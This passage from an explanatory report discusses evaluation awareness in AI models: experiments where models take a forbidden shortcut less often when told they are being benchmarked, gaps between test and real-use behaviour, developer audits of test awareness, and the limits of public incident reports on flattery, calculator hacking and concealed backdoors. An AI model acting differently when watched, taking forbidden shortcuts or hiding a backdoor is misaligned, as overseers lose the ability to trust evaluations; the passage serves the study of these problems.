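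The important question is therefore how much recognising an evaluation changes a model's behaviour, and the evidence is mixed. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) tested Claude Fable 5.2 on a task that tempts a model to take a forbidden shortcut. The model took the shortcut in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a line saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour. For the previous version, Fable 5.1, the same line reduced the rate only from 57% to 53%. The author calls the result tentative, and it comes from a single artificial task.

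Models can also behave worse in tests than in real use. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) points out that a model may behave badly in a test because it detects that a simulation has no consequences. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared six models' decisions in safety tests with similar decisions in real use, and all six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was being evaluated made no significant difference, but correct and incorrect descriptions of what the test measured shifted the results in opposite directions. For these models, a wrong guess about the test's purpose seems to have mattered more than recognising that it was a test.

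Developers more readily report how often models recognise tests than how that recognition affects the models' behaviour. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) notes that Anthropic's own audit of Mythos 5.2 linked awareness of being tested to a concrete choice in 43% of transcripts, up from 36% for Opus 5.5. But the company gave little or no estimate of whether those choices made the model look better or worse. Without that estimate, readers can't tell whether to adjust the audit's other results up or down.

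More realistic tests partly address the problem of models recognizing evaluations. In the simulations by Williams and colleagues, models suspected they were being tested about as often as in real use, and much less often than in traditional evaluations. Kaplan cites work by Hua and co-authors, who trained a model to behave differently in tests, then altered its activations so that it behaved in a test as it did with users. This method requires access to the model's internals.

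### What reported cases can establish

The incidents at Anthropic and OpenAI show that a deployed model can get noticeably worse while its developer's tests look normal, but not how often this happens. Companies usually have no reason to report the bad updates their tests catch, so outsiders can't compare the number of failures caught with the number missed.

The incidents that become public are also the conspicuous ones. Users noticed flattery, forgetfulness and broken code because these appeared in ordinary conversations. Calculator hacking occurred at a rate of 35 cases per 100,000 replies, so one person would find it very hard to recognise as a pattern from their own use. OpenAI measured it by grading large numbers of real conversations, which it acknowledges outside evaluators generally can't see.

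Live monitoring doesn't depend on complaints, so its counts better show how often services change, though not how often the changes do harm. None of the company incidents described here involved a backdoor or a disposition that the model concealed. This is only weak evidence that either is rare in deployed models, because a backdoor that worked as intended would give ordinary users no reason to complain.
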